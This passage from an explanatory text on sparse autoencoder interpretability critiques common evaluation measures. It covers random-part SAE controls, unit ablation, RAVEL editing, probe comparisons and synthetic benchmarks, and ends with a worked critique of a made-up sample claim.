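- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder directions stay random, and training can change the thresholds and the decoder.
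- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each decoder direction can move, but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

The main experiments used the residual stream in the middle of Gemma 2 2B and dictionaries with 73,728 units. The restricted SAEs came close to fully trained ones on four common measures:

| Measure | Fully trained SAEs | Restricted SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
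| Automated interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Sparse probing | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that these measures can't establish that an SAE has learned meaningful features. The conclusion is reasonable, but the restricted SAEs are less random than they may sound. With a frozen decoder, the encoder can still learn when each unit should fire, and interpretability scores depend on when units fire. A high score for these units therefore doesn't mean that random activity looks interpretable.

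The soft-frozen version can also learn a good deal about directions. Suppose a feature's direction $\mathbf{g}$ is at right angles to a unit's random starting direction $\mathbf{r}$. The unit can move to $0.8\,\mathbf{r}+0.6\,\mathbf{g}$, which has a cosine of 0.6 with the feature and so meets the looser threshold for neuron-aligned units. The soft-frozen SAE's good results therefore show that a dictionary can score well while its directions are far from accurate, but they don't show that the dictionary has learned nothing.

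The control is most useful for judging the size of a score. The trained SAE's interpretability score of 0.90, for example, is only 0.03 higher than the scores of the restricted SAEs. Researchers should compare a new SAE design with its own restricted versions, at the same L0 and dictionary size.

### Removing a unit and forcing it on

None of these controls shows directly whether the transformer uses a particular unit. For that, researchers change the unit's activity and see what happens. Bricken and colleagues removed the Arabic-script unit from a text as follows:

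1. Run the transformer up to the MLP activations and compute the unit's activation $f_i$ on each token.
2. Subtract $f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i$ from the MLP activations, leaving everything else unchanged, including whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct.
3. Run the rest of the transformer and compare its predictions with the original ones.

Without the unit, the model predicted Arabic-script tokens less well. The effect was larger where the unit had been more active. The only tokens the model predicted better without it were punctuation marks shared with other scripts.

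They also gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10, separated by commas, and forced the unit to its highest observed activation. The model would normally continue counting, but it instead produced text that fitted the Arabic-script interpretation.

These tests are stronger evidence than the unit's effects on the logits alone. The logit calculation could exaggerate the importance of the unit if the unit's activations were too small to matter, or if it fired only where other parts of the model had already made Arabic tokens very unlikely.

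However, removing a unit doesn't show whether it merges two features. If the transformer represents "the" and physics separately, a unit along the sum of their directions still affects predictions about both. Removing it would lower the probability of physics nouns after "the", as we would expect from its label. Forcing a unit on is even weaker evidence, because the unit may never naturally activate that strongly on, for example, a list of numbers.

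Benchmarks extend the idea to many concepts at once. In RAVEL, the causal editing test that Korznikov and colleagues used, researchers try to change one fact about a city without changing others. They copy the activations of selected SAE units from the token "Tokyo" to the token "Paris". A perfect edit would make the model place Paris in Japan while still giving French as the language spoken there. The score averages how often the edit changes the intended fact and how well it preserves the others.

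The restricted SAEs did as well as the fully trained ones on this test. One likely reason is that RAVEL learns which units to copy, and a suitable set of units can together produce the right change even if none of them represents a country. Karvonen and colleagues raise the related problem that changing a few units can alter behaviour even when the concept is spread over many more.

In their own tests, they set units to zero instead. In one, they train a classifier on data where profession and gender are correlated, so it relies on both. They then set a small number of gender-related units, usually 20, to zero and check whether the classifier becomes better at recognising profession alone. This works only if those units contain most of the information about gender and little about profession. It therefore tests separation more directly than RAVEL, but it measures the effect on a classifier,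 so it doesn't show that the language model uses the same units.

### Comparing SAE units with ordinary classifiers

If SAE units isolate meaningful properties, they might make those properties easier to detect in text. According to Shabalin and Piotrowski, Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) tested this on the 113 yes-or-no tasks mentioned earlier and found that SAEs did not outperform standard logistic regression. Logistic regression uses labelled examples to learn one weight for each entry of the activation vector.

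This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use an SAE to detect a known property and has labelled examples of it. It is weaker evidence about whether the units are meaningful, because the classifier can learn the best direction for each task from the labels, while the SAE learns its directions without information about the tasks. An SAE might have a good unit for sentiment that still performs worse than a direction fitted to the sentiment labels.

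An SAE can also suggest properties that nobody has labelled, as it did with base64 strings that encode ordinary text. A classifier couldn't have found that distinction unless someone had already thought of it. Kantamneni and colleagues' result doesn't test this use.

### Synthetic data with known features

All these tests are difficult because nobody knows a real transformer's features. With synthetic data, researchers choose the features themselves, so they can check whether an SAE finds them.

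Korznikov and colleagues generated vectors in 100 dimensions from 3,200 random feature directions, with an average of 20 active per vector. Each SAE had 3,200 units and a target L0 of 20, matching the data. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK explained about two thirds of the variance but found only 3 of the 3,200 directions, counting a cosine similarity above 0.8 as a match. JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs did similarly badly.

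In a more realistic version, some features were thousands of times more common than others. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three designs recovered 7% to 9%, although all four explained about 71% of the variance. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common. So a dictionary can achieve good reconstruction while missing or misrepresenting most features.

This test is unusually hard. With 20 random features active in 100 dimensions, the dot product of the vector with an absent feature's direction is typically almost half as large as a real activation. About 3,180 features are absent from each vector, and around 50 of them would have dot products larger than a typical real activation by chance. For 160 active features in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions, the same calculation gives a typical dot product of about a quarter of a real activation. Real features may also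 be less randomly arranged. The 7% figure therefore doesn't estimate how many features an SAE finds in a language model.

*SynthSAEBench* uses 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time, which reduces the interference to about a fifth. It also adds complications we'd expect in language. Some features tend to occur together, and 10,880 of the features belong to hierarchies in which a specific feature can occur only with its more general parent. The SAEs have only 4,096 units because SAEs on real models probably also have fewer units than there are features.

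None of the SAE designs in the benchmark performs perfectly. Matryoshka SAEs reconstruct the data poorly, but their units match the true features best, which agrees with Karvonen and colleagues' results on real models. SAEs based on matching pursuit reconstruct the data better, but they do so by using chance overlaps between features, without learning the features themselves.

The benchmark also reproduces the poor performance of SAE units as classifiers. Here the features are known to exist and each has its own direction, so the poor performance must come from the SAEs. This makes it harder to use Kantamneni and colleagues' result as evidence that real transformers lack such features. But it does little to support using SAEs, since a method that fails on data built to suit it will probably do no better on a real transformer.

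### Judging a sample claim

Consider a made-up but typical claim about an SAE on the MLP activations of a language model:

> On average, only 20 of the SAE's 16,384 units are active, and 92% of its units match no neuron. The units score 0.90 on automated interpretability. The L1 penalty has therefore disentangled the layer into meaningful features.

The average of 20 active units shows that the SAE is sparse. If the threshold for a match is reasonable, the 92% figure shows that most units in the dictionary are not copies of individual neurons. It doesn't measure how much of the activity comes from the other 8% of units, which could account for more than half of it.

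The score of 0.90 shows that a language model can usually describe when a unit fires. But SAEs on random transformers and SAEs with random parts can score nearly as well, so the descriptions may not reflect anything the transformer learned. The score also wouldn't reveal whether a unit fails to fire on some examples because of absorption. To interpret it, we'd need to run the same test on a shuffled transformer and a restricted SAE, and report the single-token units separately.

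The evidence shows that the SAE is sparse and mostly doesn't copy neurons, but it doesn't follow that the SAE has disentangled the layer. An L1 penalty favors low total activation, which sometimes separates features and sometimes merges them. The claim includes no test of whether independent properties have separate units or whether the transformer uses any of those units.

Better evidence would justify a narrower claim. Suppose one unit fires on "the" in physics texts, rarely misses one, and fires on little else. Suppose also that a similar unit appears in four of five SAEs trained with different seeds, but not in an SAE trained on the shuffled transformer, and that removing the unit lowers the probability of physics nouns much more than removing an equally large contribution in a random direction. We could then say that the unit reliably detects "the" in physics texts and that its direction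 affects the model's predictions there. To say that the transformer has a single feature for the combination, we'd still have to show that the unit's effect isn't just the sum of one effect for "the" and another for physics.
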